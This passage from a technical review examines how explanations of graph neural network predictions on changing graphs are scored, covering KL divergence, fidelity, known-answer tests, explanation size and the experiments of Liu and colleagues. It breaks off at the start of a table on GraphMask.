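Liu and colleagues compare the probabilities of all the classes because a score based only on the highest probabilities can miss a changed prediction. In their earlier example, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), so the predicted class changes from the first to the third. The log-ratio of the two highest probabilities is 0 because both are 0.5, but the KL divergence is about 0.10.

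The sign of the log-ratio can also be misleading. Suppose the most probable class on G0 has a probability of 0.4, and a different class is the most probable on G1, with 0.3. The log-ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.29. A positive value suggests that the original class is still the most probable, but on G1 it no longer is.

Fidelity scores on a fixed graph can similarly miss changes in the predicted distribution. If the whole graph gives class probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and the explanation alone gives (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), Fid₋ for the first class is 0, a perfect score. The KL divergence is 0.38, because the third class's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.05.

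KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single target can dominate an average over many targets if the selection pushes the probability of a likely class close to zero.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing parts of a graph can produce an input unlike those in the model's training data. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with MUTAG, where a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms is the accepted explanation for why many molecules are mutagenic. To compute Fid₋, we would have to run the model on only this group's two edges, although it was trained on whole molecules, so its output might be close to arbitrary. The score could then be poor for a correct explanation or good for an incorrect one.

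Fid₊ has the same problem in reverse. If we cut a large piece out of a molecule, the prediction may change sharply because the remainder no longer looks like a molecule, even if the piece had little to do with the original prediction. *GInX-Eval* notes that the risk is greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete. Deleting an edge, such as a chemical bond, changes the graph abruptly, with no intermediate step comparable to slightly blurring an image.

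A related bias comes from the value used to replace removed elements. *GInX-Eval* points out that the test favours elements far from this value. If removing a node means setting its features to zero, removing one whose features were already near zero will hardly affect the score, however much the model relied on it.

Zheng and colleagues compare these scores with an ideal measure that avoids truncated graphs altogether. It considers all the graphs that contain a given explanation and asks how much the rest of each graph still says about the model's prediction. In their notation, an explanation function Ψ is good if

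I(Ŷ; G | 1_Ψ(G)) ≤ ζ and E[number of edges in Ψ(G)] ≤ s,

for a small ζ and a small s. The mutual information I measures how much the full graph G reduces uncertainty about the predicted class Ŷ once we know that the graph contains the explanation. No one can estimate this quantity in most applications, because there are too many possible graphs. A practical score should at least rank explanations in the same order, and Zheng and colleagues show that the three standard scores often fail to do so when deletion shifts the distribution.

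They propose a more robust family of scores and report that, on synthetic and real data, these scores agree better with comparisons against known explanations. They rule out retraining the model on truncated graphs because an evaluator often has access only to the finished model, and a retrained model would not be the one that needs explaining. They also rule out searching for adversarial perturbations because the results depend on random starting values.

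The objection is weaker for a changed graph, because KL⁻ starts from the full computation on G0 and adds paths to it, so all the unaltered paths stay in place. If a node's neighbourhood is large and mostly unchanged, the model still receives nearly all of its usual input. The objection still applies in full to a node such as J, whose only path on G0 is its own self-loop, because altered paths make up most of its computation.

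Path selection can also produce unusual hidden values in a way that subgraph deletion does not. If we add (K,K,J) to G0 without (K,J,J), the edge between J and K exists in layer 2 but not in layer 1. No input graph has an edge in only one layer, so the hidden values may be unusual even when both G0 and G1 are realistic. Subtracting contributions avoids feeding the model anything unusual, but it again assumes that the contributions are correct.

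G1 may be unrealistic. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues added 200 random edges to citation, shopping and co-authorship graphs. They left out molecules because it is hard to alter a molecule and keep it valid, but in their later paper they used molecules from MUTAG and added or deleted five edges at random. The other datasets in that paper have time stamps, so G0 and G1 are snapshots of real review sites, social networks and trust networks. Results on these snapshots are better evidence of how the methods would work in practice.

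### When a method minimises its own measure

AxiomPath-Convex chooses its weights by minimising KL(Pr(G1) ‖ Pr(x)), where Pr(x) is the prediction with weighted paths. KL⁻ has the same form, but with the selected paths at full weight. The two differ only because the weights are rounded and, if the evaluator reruns the model, because the contributions contain errors. A low KL⁻ therefore shows mainly that the solver worked and that rounding had little effect.

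Liu and colleagues recognised this problem. They write that they designed the 2022 measure to differ from the objective so that AxiomPath-Convex would have less of an advantage. In the later paper, they report KL⁺ in the main text and most of the KL⁻ results in the appendix.

KL⁺ is the more independent check, but not fully independent, because both measures depend on the omitted contributions R when we compute them by addition and subtraction, as shown above. If R is zero, or shifts all logits equally, both measures are zero. A method that lowers one will usually lower the other, except when the predictions on G0 and G1 weight the classes very differently. In the five-path example, AxiomPath-Convex selects (K,L,J) and (J,L,J), which has the lowest KL⁺ of all ten pairs, although the method never computes KL⁺. Computing KL⁺ by rerunning the model makes it more independent, because it can then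 expose incorrect contributions.

Other methods also have this overlap between training goal and evaluation measure. The training goal of FlowX-nec is close to what Fidelity+ measures, and those of FlowX-suf and GNNExplainer are close to what Fidelity− measures. The untrained version of FlowX is a fairer test of FlowX's path scores because it optimises neither measure.

GNN-LRP explains the prediction on G1 without considering G0, so a lower KL⁻ for AxiomPath-Convex may show only that it is designed for the right objective. Optimising what users care about is reasonable, and if they want five paths that reproduce the new prediction, a method that searches for exactly those paths should do best. But testing the convex optimisation itself would require comparing it with methods that have the same objective, such as greedy selection on the same contributions.

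### Known answers and what the model uses

Another approach compares the explanation with a known answer instead of using removal. Researchers generate data in which a particular pattern determines the label, train a model on it and check whether the explanation contains the pattern. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* lists two common scores. The F1 score combines the share of selected edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that the method selected. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

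Both scores measure how well an explanation matches the researchers' pattern, not how well it matches what the model used. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raise this objection in their 2021 paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. In BA-2motif, for example, each graph contains either a circle or a house, and a house has six edges. If a model has learned to recognise houses from three of those edges, a faithful explanation selects those three and gets an F1 score of 0.67. An explanation that marks the whole house gets a score of 1, although half of its edges played no part in the prediction. For a graph with a circle, the model might rely on the absence of a house, in which case no edge in the circle is the reason for the prediction.

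In their infection test, Xiong and colleagues treat the recorded chain of transmission as the correct answer because, they write, well-trained GNNs "are expected to use" it. Their model was nearly as accurate as the oracle, which makes this assumption more plausible, since a model that ignored how infections spread would probably do worse. But high accuracy doesn't show that the model used that particular chain. Several chains could have infected the same person, and chance determined which one did. The best possible prediction takes all of them into account, so even an ideal model would not favour a chain just because it was the one recorded.

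A similar question applies to the traffic maps of Gui and colleagues, whose GNNs predicted with 100% accuracy whether cars or bicycles formed more streams through an intersection. The node features indicate the type of traffic, so a model might succeed by counting vehicle types near the intersection, without following any stream from one road to another. If so, a method would get a perfect score for finding the complete streams even though the model did not follow them.

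Zheng and colleagues prove a partial defence of known answers. Suppose a model has an error rate of ε, and its explanations leave at most ζ of information about its predictions in the rest of the graph. Then the amount they leave about the true labels is at most

ζ + h(ε) + ε · log(c − 1),

where c is the number of classes and h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε). For an accurate model, a good explanation of its predictions is therefore also a good explanation of the labels. The theorem requires that if one graph's explanation appears inside another graph, it is the other graph's explanation too. Zheng and colleagues say that this holds for the known answers in several popular datasets, including BA-2motif and MUTAG.

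The guarantee is loose at ordinary error rates. With two classes, ζ = 0 and an error rate of 5%, the bound is 0.29 bits, while a two-class label carries at most 1 bit. At an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.08 bits. The theorem also provides no way to distinguish between redundant patterns. If every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contained the same two groups of atoms, and no other molecule contained either, each group would predict the label perfectly. Even the ideal measure would accept both groups, although the model might use only one.

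Known answers are also rare for paths. In 2022, Liu and colleagues chose not to use a popular family of synthetic graphs because its patterns, such as grids and trees, are not simple paths. A safer test would use a GNN with weights set by hand, like the one in the three-node example, so that we can work out what each path does. A faithful method would have to pass this test, but passing would not be enough to show that the method is faithful on trained models, which are much more complex.

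### Tests that need no known answer

A more basic check is the randomisation test, which replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the model learned. Gui and colleagues use this test to criticise GNN-LRP. They argue that GNN-LRP belongs to a family of methods that multiply gradients by inputs, and they cite a 2018 study of saliency maps in which that family failed the test. This evidence is indirect. The formula for a path's score contains the weights of every layer, so the scores do change with the parameters. But selection depends on the order of the paths, and an evaluator could check in a few minutes whether that order changes under each scoring rule.

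Some designers try to avoid the problem by building GNNs that produce an explanation as part of each prediction, which in principle makes the explanation faithful by construction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these models with different measures of faithfulness and found limitations in both the models and the measures. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa, Teso and Passerini, 2025) takes up the same question.

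*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) suggests that explanations can be less faithful when a self-explainable GNN must learn a threshold rule as well as a pattern of edges. The paper adds a simple linear classifier alongside the GNN. In its TopoFeature dataset, the label depends on both the pattern and the rule, so the GNN can look for the pattern and leave the rule to the linear classifier. Adding the classifier raised the faithfulness score almost tenfold in some settings. The score did not change significantly on GOODMotif, where the linear classifier offers no advantage.

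The result suggests that an explanation can be unfaithful because its format cannot express what the model does. A subgraph can show a pattern but not that a quantity has to reach a threshold, and a list of paths has the same limitation. If a model predicts fraud when an account has at least ten suspicious neighbours, ten paths with equal scores would show where the evidence came from, but not that nine neighbours would have been too few.

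## Measuring conciseness, and how the methods compare at equal size

Selecting every altered path gives a perfect score on both KL⁺ and KL⁻, so a faithfulness score means little unless we know how many paths were selected. A method that needs 50 paths to reproduce a prediction explains it less well than one that needs five.

### Counting paths, edges and nodes

The simplest measure of size is the number of selected paths, n. It suits an explanation that a user reads as a list, but it ignores how much the paths overlap. On G1 in the three-node example, five paths end at J, and together they use only the edges J–K and K–L. If J instead had five neighbours, each with one further neighbour of its own, an explanation could select the five paths that start at the outer nodes, and these would share only J.

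| Set of five paths | Layer edges | Edges in the input graph | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five paths in the three-node example | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Five separate branches | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The middle column leaves out self-loops, which a drawing of the graph would not normally show. A set of n paths through a T-layer model covers at most n × T edges and can cover far fewer. In a three-layer model, eight paths that end at J use no nodes besides J and K, so a set of five paths may cover only one edge.

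The number of distinct edges is the better measure of conciseness when users see the explanation as highlighted edges in a drawing, and the number of paths is better when they have to follow each path through the layers. Neither measures whether the paths add anything to one another. For example, ten near-identical paths cover few edges, but a user learns little from the last nine.

A third measure is the share of the candidates that the explanation keeps. Liu and Xie use its complement, sparsity, which for edges is

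1 − (number of selected edges) / (number of changed edges).

At a sparsity of 0.98, an explanation contains one edge if 50 changed and 100 edges if 5,000 changed. Equal sparsity therefore lets methods that select the same kind of edge use the same number of edges on the same target, but it doesn't make explanations of different targets equally readable. It can also favour one kind of edge over another. In a two-layer model, a changed input edge usually corresponds to two changed layer edges, so at equal sparsity an explanation made of layer edges may contain twice as many items as one made of input edges.

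None of these measures shows how many paths a person can use. Liu and Xie argue that message flows are the hardest kind of explanation to read, but they don't test this on readers. For the risk of cognitive overload, they cite a 2020 study of how people understand explanations of reinforcement learning, a different kind of system. Zhang et al. and Chang et al. asked people which explanation they preferred, not how many paths they could follow. A more useful test would be to show people different numbers of paths and ask them to predict what the model does when an edge is removed.

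### Why one budget is not enough

Researchers can give every method the same budget, or vary the budget and plot faithfulness against it. The curve is more informative because the methods may rank differently at different budgets. The example in which five altered paths change the logits from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1) is small enough that we can calculate the whole curve. The table gives KL⁻, where lower is better. With no paths selected, it is 1.15.

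| Paths | AxiomPath-Topk | AxiomPath-Linear | New class minus old | AxiomPath-Convex | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.10 or 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking paths by the new class minus the old one does much better than AxiomPath-Linear with one or two paths, but much worse with four. With three, its result depends on how it breaks the tie between (J,K,J) and (L,K,J), which both score 0.5. AxiomPath-Convex finds the best set of one or three paths, but not of two or four. Comparing the methods at a single size could therefore lead to quite different conclusions, depending on the size chosen.

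Selecting more paths does not always help. The best set of four leaves a larger divergence than the best set of three, because a budget of exactly four forces the method to include a path it would be better without. Every method scores 0 once it has selected all the candidates, so budgets close to the number of candidates do not distinguish good methods from bad ones.

### The 2022 experiments

Liu and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on seven graphs of citations, co-purchased products and co-authors. They trained a GNN on each graph, added 200 random edges, and explained the nodes whose predictions changed. They repeated this ten times. They scored each method by their ratio for the removal test, where lower is better.

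Each node had ten budgets, which depended on its number of altered paths.

| Altered paths | Budgets |
|---|---|
| 11 to 30 | 1, 2, 3, … 10 |
| 31 to 100 | 10, 12, 14, … 28 |
| More than 100 | 10, 15, 20, … 55 |

Some of these explanations left out very few of the altered paths. With a budget of 10, the explanation for a node with 11 altered paths includes 91% of them, and with a budget of 28, the explanation for a node with 31 includes 90%. The lower budgets are therefore a better test of how well a method selects paths.

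AxiomPath-Convex had the lowest average ratio on all seven graphs at every budget level. The DeepLIFT ranking, by the new class minus the old one, came second, and AxiomPath-Linear came third, ahead of AxiomPath-Topk. Liu and colleagues published these results only as plots, without a table of values. They describe the gap between first and second place as significant on Cora, Citeseer and the two Amazon graphs, and as smaller on PubMed and the two co-author graphs. AxiomPath-Convex also came first on every graph when they repeated the experiment with a three-layer GNN.

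The results of AxiomPath-Convex varied less between runs than those of the other methods on six of the seven graphs with two-layer GNNs, and on five with three-layer GNNs. The exception with two-layer GNNs was PubMed, where the results of AxiomPath-Topk varied less at the two largest budget levels.

Oddly, GNN-LRP's ratio began to rise after a certain budget on every graph. One likely reason is that it could select unaltered paths, which have no part in the change. Removing such a path from G1 can move the prediction away from the one on G0. According to the description of the baselines, GNN-LRP and a simple gradient method could select from both old and new paths, while the DeepLIFT ranking could select only altered ones. However, the paper also states that all methods removed edges from the same set of paths, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

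### The later experiments

For their later paper, Liu and colleagues used graphs that had changed over time. They classified nodes in three graphs of Yelp reviews, the largest with 873,919 nodes and 3.3 million edges, and in two graphs of rumours spreading on Twitter and Weibo. They predicted links in two graphs of trust between bitcoin traders and one of messages between students. For whole-graph predictions, they used the molecules in MUTAG.

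Every GNN had two layers, with 16 hidden units per node. The researchers trained each model once and kept it fixed while the graph changed. They explained any prediction that changed by more than 0.001 in KL divergence.

To get pairs of graphs with both added and removed edges, Liu and colleagues moved a time window forward. On one Yelp graph, for example, the first window covers months 78 to 84 and the next covers 80 to 86, so new reviews enter as old ones drop out. The added edges therefore represent real events, but edges disappear because of their age, not because a user deleted a review. The changes to MUTAG are even more artificial. Adding or deleting five random edges is a large change for molecules that average about 20 edges, although Liu and colleagues describe these changes as slight.

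Each target had five budgets within a range set by the task and the number of altered paths.

| Altered paths | Nodes | Links | Whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 100 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 101 to 500 | 6 to 10 | 10 to 18 | 3 to 7 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 10 to 14 | 10 to 50 | 6 to 10 |
| More than 1,000 | 15 to 19 | 60 to 100 | 10 to 14 |

These budgets are mostly much tighter than those of 2022. When a node has 1,001 altered paths, its explanation keeps less than 2% of them. But the limits depend on the number of altered paths, not on how many a reader can take in. An explanation of a link may contain 100 paths, which few people would call concise. The results are also reported by budget level, and level three allows 3 paths for one node and 17 for another. An average at that level may therefore combine explanations of very different lengths.

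AxiomPath-Convex had the lowest average KL⁺ at all budget levels on every dataset. Liu and colleagues again give only plots. For node classification, they report a significant gap over the second-best method in six settings but list only five: all three kinds of change on YelpChi and two of the three on Weibo. In the other settings, they describe AxiomPath-Convex as slightly better than or comparable to the second-best method. The gaps were larger for links and molecules. Liu and colleagues also report a clear lead on KL⁻, but this is weaker evidence because AxiomPath-Convex minimises nearly the same quantity.

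The most surprising difference between the two papers is how much worse the DeepLIFT ranking does in the later one. It was the closest competitor in 2022, but Liu and colleagues later write that it "always" fails to find the paths that explain the change. They attribute this to the method being designed for static graphs, which doesn't explain why it did well before.

The choice of targets may explain it better. In 2022, the ranking subtracted a path's contribution to the old class from its contribution to the new one. Every path would score zero if the predicted class stayed the same, so the targets were presumably nodes whose class changed. The later paper also includes small changes that leave the predicted class the same. For these, the ranking uses only the contribution to that class. If it ranks by signed score, it can select paths that work against the change. For example, if the probability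 of the predicted class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the highest-ranked paths are those that raised that class's logit, although the task is to explain why its probability fell.

### What the comparison isolates

The methods in the later paper differ in how they score paths as well as in how they select them.

| Method | Score of a path | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sum of the gradients of its edges, compared between G0 and G1 | Ranking |
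| GNNExplainer | Sum of the learned weights of its edges on G1 | Ranking |
| GNN-LRP | Relevance for one class on G1 | Ranking |
| DeepLIFT | Contribution to the new class minus the old, or to one class if it stays the same | Ranking |
| AxiomPath-Topk | Contributions added up over all classes | Ranking |
| AxiomPath-Linear | Contributions weighted by the new probabilities | Ranking |
| AxiomPath-Convex | Contributions to all classes | Joint |

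The first three methods do not use the DeepLIFT contributions, so their poor results could come from the scores, the ranking or both. GNNExplainer's poor result was predictable. Liu and colleagues had left it out in 2022 because combining its edge weights into paths gave much worse fidelity, but they included it in that form in the later paper.

AxiomPath-Topk and AxiomPath-Linear start from the same contributions as AxiomPath-Convex, but both give high scores to paths that raise all logits equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that modelling the geometry of the distributions has an "obvious advantage" over linear scores. That conclusion is too strong, because a linear score without this flaw might have done much better.

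That leaves the DeepLIFT ranking on targets whose predicted class changed, so the 2022 experiments are the better test of joint selection. The ranking considers only two classes, so we expect joint selection to help most on graphs with many classes. The results roughly fit this. The four graphs with a large gap have 6 to 10 classes, while PubMed has three and one co-author graph has five. The other co-author graph is an exception, with 15 classes and a smaller gap. Part of joint selection's advantage may therefore come from considering every class, which a ranking can also do.

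Several of the later tasks, including rumour detection and link prediction, have only two classes. On these tasks, joint selection can do better than ranking by the difference between the logits only if some contributions have opposite signs. The plots do not show how often they did.

If AxiomPath-Convex also beat greedy selection and ranking by the gradient at zero weights, with all three methods using the same contributions and budgets, we could attribute its advantage to the optimisation.

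The evidence in both papers comes from one research group. Liu and Xie later tested a related method on many of the same datasets, but they selected layer edges and did not include AxiomPath-Convex as a baseline, so their results are not a replication. Liu is the lead author of all three papers.

### Predictions close to certainty

Liu and colleagues plotted KL⁺ and KL⁻ against the size of the original change in prediction for three kinds of task. AxiomPath-Convex did worst, with high KL values, on some targets whose predictions had hardly changed. For many of these targets, one class had a predicted probability close to 1 on G0 or G1. The researchers suggest that in such cases a few paths cannot move the distribution close enough to its target.

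Two examples of our own show how this can happen. In the first, a two-class model has equal logits on G0, and 69 altered paths each raise the first class's logit by 0.1. The probability of that class rises from 0.5 to 0.999. If we remove five of the paths from G1, the probability falls only to 0.998, and KL⁺ falls from 2.76 to 2.51. If there were only four such paths, the probability would rise to 0.60, and those four would explain the entire change. The paths are equally strong in both cases, but it takes many more of them to bring the probability close to 1.

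This explains why large changes are hard to account for, but not why some small ones are. For those, it matters more that softmax is nearly flat near certainty. Suppose the probability of a class rises from 0.99 to 0.999, which means the difference between the logits rises by 2.3. Some paths increase the difference and others reduce it, and a method selects a set that increases it by 8.

| Measure | Nothing selected | Set that overshoots |
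|---|---|---|
| KL⁻ | 0.0067 | 0.0047 |
| KL⁺ | 0.014 | 1.32 |

The set overshoots by 5.7, but KL⁻ improves slightly because the probability can rise only from 0.999 to nearly 1. When we remove the same paths from G1, the error has the opposite sign, and the probability falls to 0.25 instead of returning to 0.99. Minimising KL⁻ can therefore leave a large error in the logits that shows up in KL⁺. The change in this example exceeds the 0.001 threshold, so the experiments may have included targets like this.

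When removing the selected paths gives a worse KL⁺ than removing nothing, as it does here, the explanation does not account for the change.

### Running time

AxiomPath-Convex and AxiomPath-Linear were the slowest path-scoring methods in the later paper, followed by the DeepLIFT ranking and AxiomPath-Topk. GNN-LRP and the gradient method were the fastest. GNNExplainer was slower than AxiomPath-Convex on small graphs but faster than the DeepLIFT ranking on large ones. Liu and colleagues again plot the times and consider the total acceptable.

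AxiomPath-Linear did not need to be slow, because sorting the paths by their scores gives the same selection in a fraction of a second, even for a million paths.

AxiomPath-Convex has to find the altered paths, calculate their contributions and solve for the weights. The slowest step depended on the graph. In two of the four cases that Liu and colleagues examined, there were many altered paths and solving for the weights took longest. In the other two, the graphs were less regular, and finding and scoring the paths could take most of the time. Liu and Xie similarly report that, in their method based on layer edges, searching and selecting take most of the running time on large graphs.

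In the 2022 experiments, optimisation took a reasonable amount of time except in two cases on the Amazon data, where an added edge created very many paths. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow cases to the general-purpose solver and suggest a custom one that stops early. This seems plausible because the gradient is quick to compute. The objective depends on the weights only through one logit per class, so each of the gradient's two passes takes roughly one multiplication per path and class. With 10,000 paths and ten classes, that is about 200,000 multiplications in total, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond.

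With a faster solver, a joint method would still have to list every altered path. It needs the contributions of all the candidates, because a path with a low score may be the one that corrects an overshoot. The search methods of Xiong and colleagues avoid listing every path, but they return only the highest-scoring ones.

### Case studies on Cora and MUTAG

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the selected paths made sense. They added and removed random edges in the Cora citation graph and took the papers whose predicted topic changed. They then counted how many nodes on the selected paths truly belonged to the old topic and how many to the new one. They expected more papers on the new topic in added paths and more on the old topic in removed paths. The percentages, averaged over ten runs, matched these expectations.

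This is reassuring, but it lacks a comparison with the altered paths that the method did not select. Papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so a GNN trained on Cora learns to rely on the topics of a paper's neighbours. If new edges change a prediction from one topic to another, many of the new neighbours probably belong to the second topic, so even randomly chosen added paths might show the expected pattern.

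On MUTAG, the researchers added or removed bonds to form or break rings, and highlighted the selected paths in the molecule. Adding these paths to G0 or removing them from G1 brought KL⁻ and KL⁺ close to zero. These examples show that a small selection of paths can account for a change in a molecule, but they don't show how often this happens.

The drawings mark the bonds on the selected paths in red. This makes the explanation look more concise, because a reader sees fewer items than the method selected, but it hides the layer in which a path crossed each bond.

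## Paths that share edges, and selecting layer edges instead

A GNN has no separate part for each path, although the selection methods above treat paths as parts that can be added to a prediction or removed from it. Most of a GNN's layer edges carry several paths, and the network sums all the messages that reach a node before applying the ReLU. Some researchers therefore select layer edges instead.

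The difficulty appears in the three-node example if L's feature changes to −4 while J and K keep −1 and 3. On G1, K's layer-1 value is −1 + 3 − 4 = −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. J's layer-1 value is still 2, and J passes it to itself, so the output is 2. All of this output is attributed to (K,J,J). The path (K,K,J) scores 0 because K passes on zero. Yet if we run the model with only the two layer edges of (K,K,J), K receives only its own 3, and J's output is 3.

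The 0 is the path's share of the output when L's message is present, and the 3 is its effect in isolation. The path (L,K,J) also scores 0, although L's message makes the ReLU at K output 0. Removing that message raises J's output from 2 to 4.

### Switching one path on can open others

A two-layer model that predicts a label for one node is fairly easy to handle when edges are only added or removed, because every path has its own first-layer edge and we can block one path without blocking any other. This no longer works with three layers. Suppose we select (A,B,C,J) and (D,B,E,J), which meet at B in layer 1. The six layer edges they need also carry (A,B,E,J) and (D,B,C,J), which we did not select.

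Liu and Xie point out a conflict that appears even with two layers if edge weights can take any value. In their example, the weight of the edge between K and L rises from 0.4 to 0.42, and the weight between L and J falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Suppose we select the path (K,L,J) but not (J,L,J). The step from L to J then needs the new weight of 0.1 for the selected path and the old weight of 0.3 for the other. The model cannot use both, because L combines the messages from K and J into one vector before sending it on.

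Without the ReLU, we could avoid the conflict by computing each path separately and adding the results. In a real model, giving each path its own copy of L would not solve it, because each copy would apply the ReLU to one message instead of to the sum of the messages. That is how (K,K,J) gave 3 above.

### Attributing a change in edge weights

Liu and Xie still begin by scoring paths. They split the change in a node's value before the ReLU into two parts:

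Δz_V = Σ_U [a_UV(G0) · Δh_U + Δa_UV · h_U(G1)] · θ.

The first part is the change in a neighbour's vector, passed on at the old edge weight. The second is the change in the edge weight, applied to the neighbour's new vector. Repeating this split at every layer gives each path one term for every layer in which its edge weight changed. For (K,L,J), with one feature per node and model weights of 1, the contribution is

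C = Δa_KL · a_LJ(G0) · h_K · (Δh_L/Δz_L) + a_KL(G1) · Δa_LJ · h_K · (h_L(G1)/z_L(G1)).

If K's feature is 1 and L's ReLU is open on both graphs, this gives 0.02 × 0.3 − 0.42 × 0.2 = −0.078. This matches the change in the product of the weights along the path, which falls from 0.12 to 0.042.

The formula includes Liu and colleagues' earlier rule for added edges as a special case. A new edge has an old weight of zero, so any term that uses the old weight of a later new edge is zero. Only the term for the new edge nearest the output remains, as in the DeepLIFT scores for the three-node example.

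The method also covers GCNs, where adding an edge changes the weights of existing edges. If J has a feature of 1 and its self-loop's weight falls from 1 to 1/2, the path (J,J,J) contributes −1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1/2) = −3/4. Graph attention networks compute edge weights from the node vectors. For these networks, the method can identify important changes in the weights but cannot trace them back to the added or removed edges.

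### Dividing a path's contribution among its layer edges

The next step divides each path's contribution among the layer edges whose weights changed. Liu and Xie use Shapley values for each path, with its changed layer edges as the players. An equal split would give −0.039 to each of the two steps of (K,L,J), but they should not get the same score because the first weight rose and the second fell.

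In this example, changing only the first weight raises the path's product by 0.006, and changing only the second lowers it by 0.08. Averaging over the two possible orders gives 0.004 to the step from K to L and −0.082 to the step from L to J, which still add up to −0.078. A layer edge's score is the sum of its shares from all altered paths, so completeness carries over from paths to layer edges.

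In the version of the three-node example with features −1, 3 and −1, adding J–K raises J's output from 0 to 3. The altered paths contribute 2, −1, 3 and −1.

| New layer edge | Source of its score | Score | Rise in J's output if we add only this edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| K to J, layer 1 | All of (K,J,J) | 2 | 2 |
| K to J, layer 2 | All of (K,K,J) and (L,K,J), half of (J,K,J) | 1.5 | 2 |
| J to K, layer 1 | Half of (J,K,J) | −0.5 | 0 |

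The path (J,K,J) needs two new layer edges, and neither affects it without the other, so each gets half of the path's −1.

This division takes more work than scoring paths alone. A program must first find every altered path, then evaluate up to 2^T − 1 combinations of layer edges for each one. Selecting layer edges therefore still requires an exponential search for paths in deep models.

### Selecting layer edges and running the result

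To choose n layer edges, Liu and Xie minimise the same KL divergence as AxiomPath-Convex, with layer-edge scores in place of path contributions. The solution defines a model that can be run, in which the selected layer edges take their weights from G1 and all others keep their weights from G0. To evaluate an explanation, they run this model and compute the divergence between its prediction and the prediction on G1.

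However, the optimisation assumes that this model's logits equal the old logits plus the selected scores. This holds when we select every changed layer edge, but not always when we select fewer. In the table above, the two edges from K to J have a total score of 3.5. If we add both to G0 and run the model, J's output is 4, because J's negative message no longer reaches K.

The error can be much larger when edges affect the output only in combination. Suppose L–K and K–J are both new, J and K have features of 0, and L's features raise J's output by 4 through (L,K,J). Each of the two layer edges scores 2. With a budget of one layer edge, the optimisation predicts a rise of 2, but the model's output does not change. Selecting the whole path would avoid this error.

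Rerunning the model exposes such errors but does not correct the scores. For example, in the version with a feature of −4, every path through K scores zero, so no division of those scores can show that L's message lowers the output.

### How well the method did

Liu and Xie's paper and its appendix cover eleven datasets (four for node classification, three for link prediction and four for graph classification), although the abstract mentions eight. All models had two layers. The researchers tested both recorded changes, such as new reviews, and simulated ones, in which they altered the weights of 40% to 100% of the edges.

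Their method, AxiomLayeredge, had the lowest average divergence on the real changing graphs at every explanation size, except for some sizes on Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours. On the simulated changes, the exceptions were Pheme, Weibo and some sizes on YelpNYC. The results appear only as curves, so we cannot say how large the gaps are. The explanations were small relative to the total change, keeping between 0.2% and 10% of the changed elements on the real graphs.

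The researchers converted the results of all five baselines (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and FlowX) into input edges. This gives layer edges an advantage, because at equal sparsity a method may select twice as many layer edges as input edges. Any choice of input edges can then be reproduced with layer edges, so the best choice of layer edges is at least as good as the best choice of input edges.

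Another variant, AxiomEdge, allows a fairer comparison because it selects input edges, as the baselines do. It beat all five baselines in eight settings, so the advantage over them does not come only from selecting layer edges. AxiomLayeredge also had a lower divergence than a version that divided each path's contribution equally, with large gaps on Pheme and Weibo, which supports the Shapley step. None of the comparisons tests layer edges against jointly selected paths.

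One other experiment reports numerical results and has a known correct answer. The researchers generated 1,000 graphs containing a house and 1,000 containing a circle. They broke each pattern by deleting one edge, made slight changes to edges outside the pattern, and tested whether each method could identify the edge responsible for the change.

| Method | Circle, correct | House, correct |
|---|---|---|
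| Liu and Xie | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 88.5% | 99.0% |
| GNNExplainer | 90.7% | 36.2% |
| PGExplainer | 47.7% | 60.3% |
| FlowX | 41.6% | 2.4% |
| GNN-LRP | 11.5% | 17.6% |

The test is easier than it looks, because in the two graphs the paper shows, choosing the edge whose weight changed most would give the right answer without looking at the model. The deleted edge's weight falls from 1 to 0, while the other altered weights stay at 0.91 or above. The models were also only 75.5% accurate on circles and 84.7% on houses, so the deleted edge may not always explain their predictions.

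### GraphMask and hindsight bias

The idea of selecting layer edges predates this work. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduced GraphMask, which determines whether the model needs the message sent along each edge at each layer. GraphMask explains predictions on a fixed graph.

GraphMask uses a small neural network to decide whether to keep each message, based on the message and the vectors of the two nodes it connects. It replaces unnecessary messages with a constant vector learned for that layer, because deleting them could disrupt a GNN that depends on nodes having many neighbours. GraphMask then runs the altered model from the first layer to the last. Training minimises the number of messages kept while holding the change in the output below a set tolerance.

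Schlichtkrull and colleagues train this small network on many examples and then apply it to new ones, to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A search that starts from a known prediction can find a tiny set of edges that reproduces it, even if the model relied on many more.

They demonstrate this with star-shaped graphs, in which 6 to 12 outer nodes connect to a centre by coloured edges. A one-layer GNN always correctly predicts whether one colour is more common than another, which requires counting every edge of both colours. But a single edge of the first colour is enough to reproduce the answer "yes", and an empty graph is enough for "no".

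| Method | Needed edges found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
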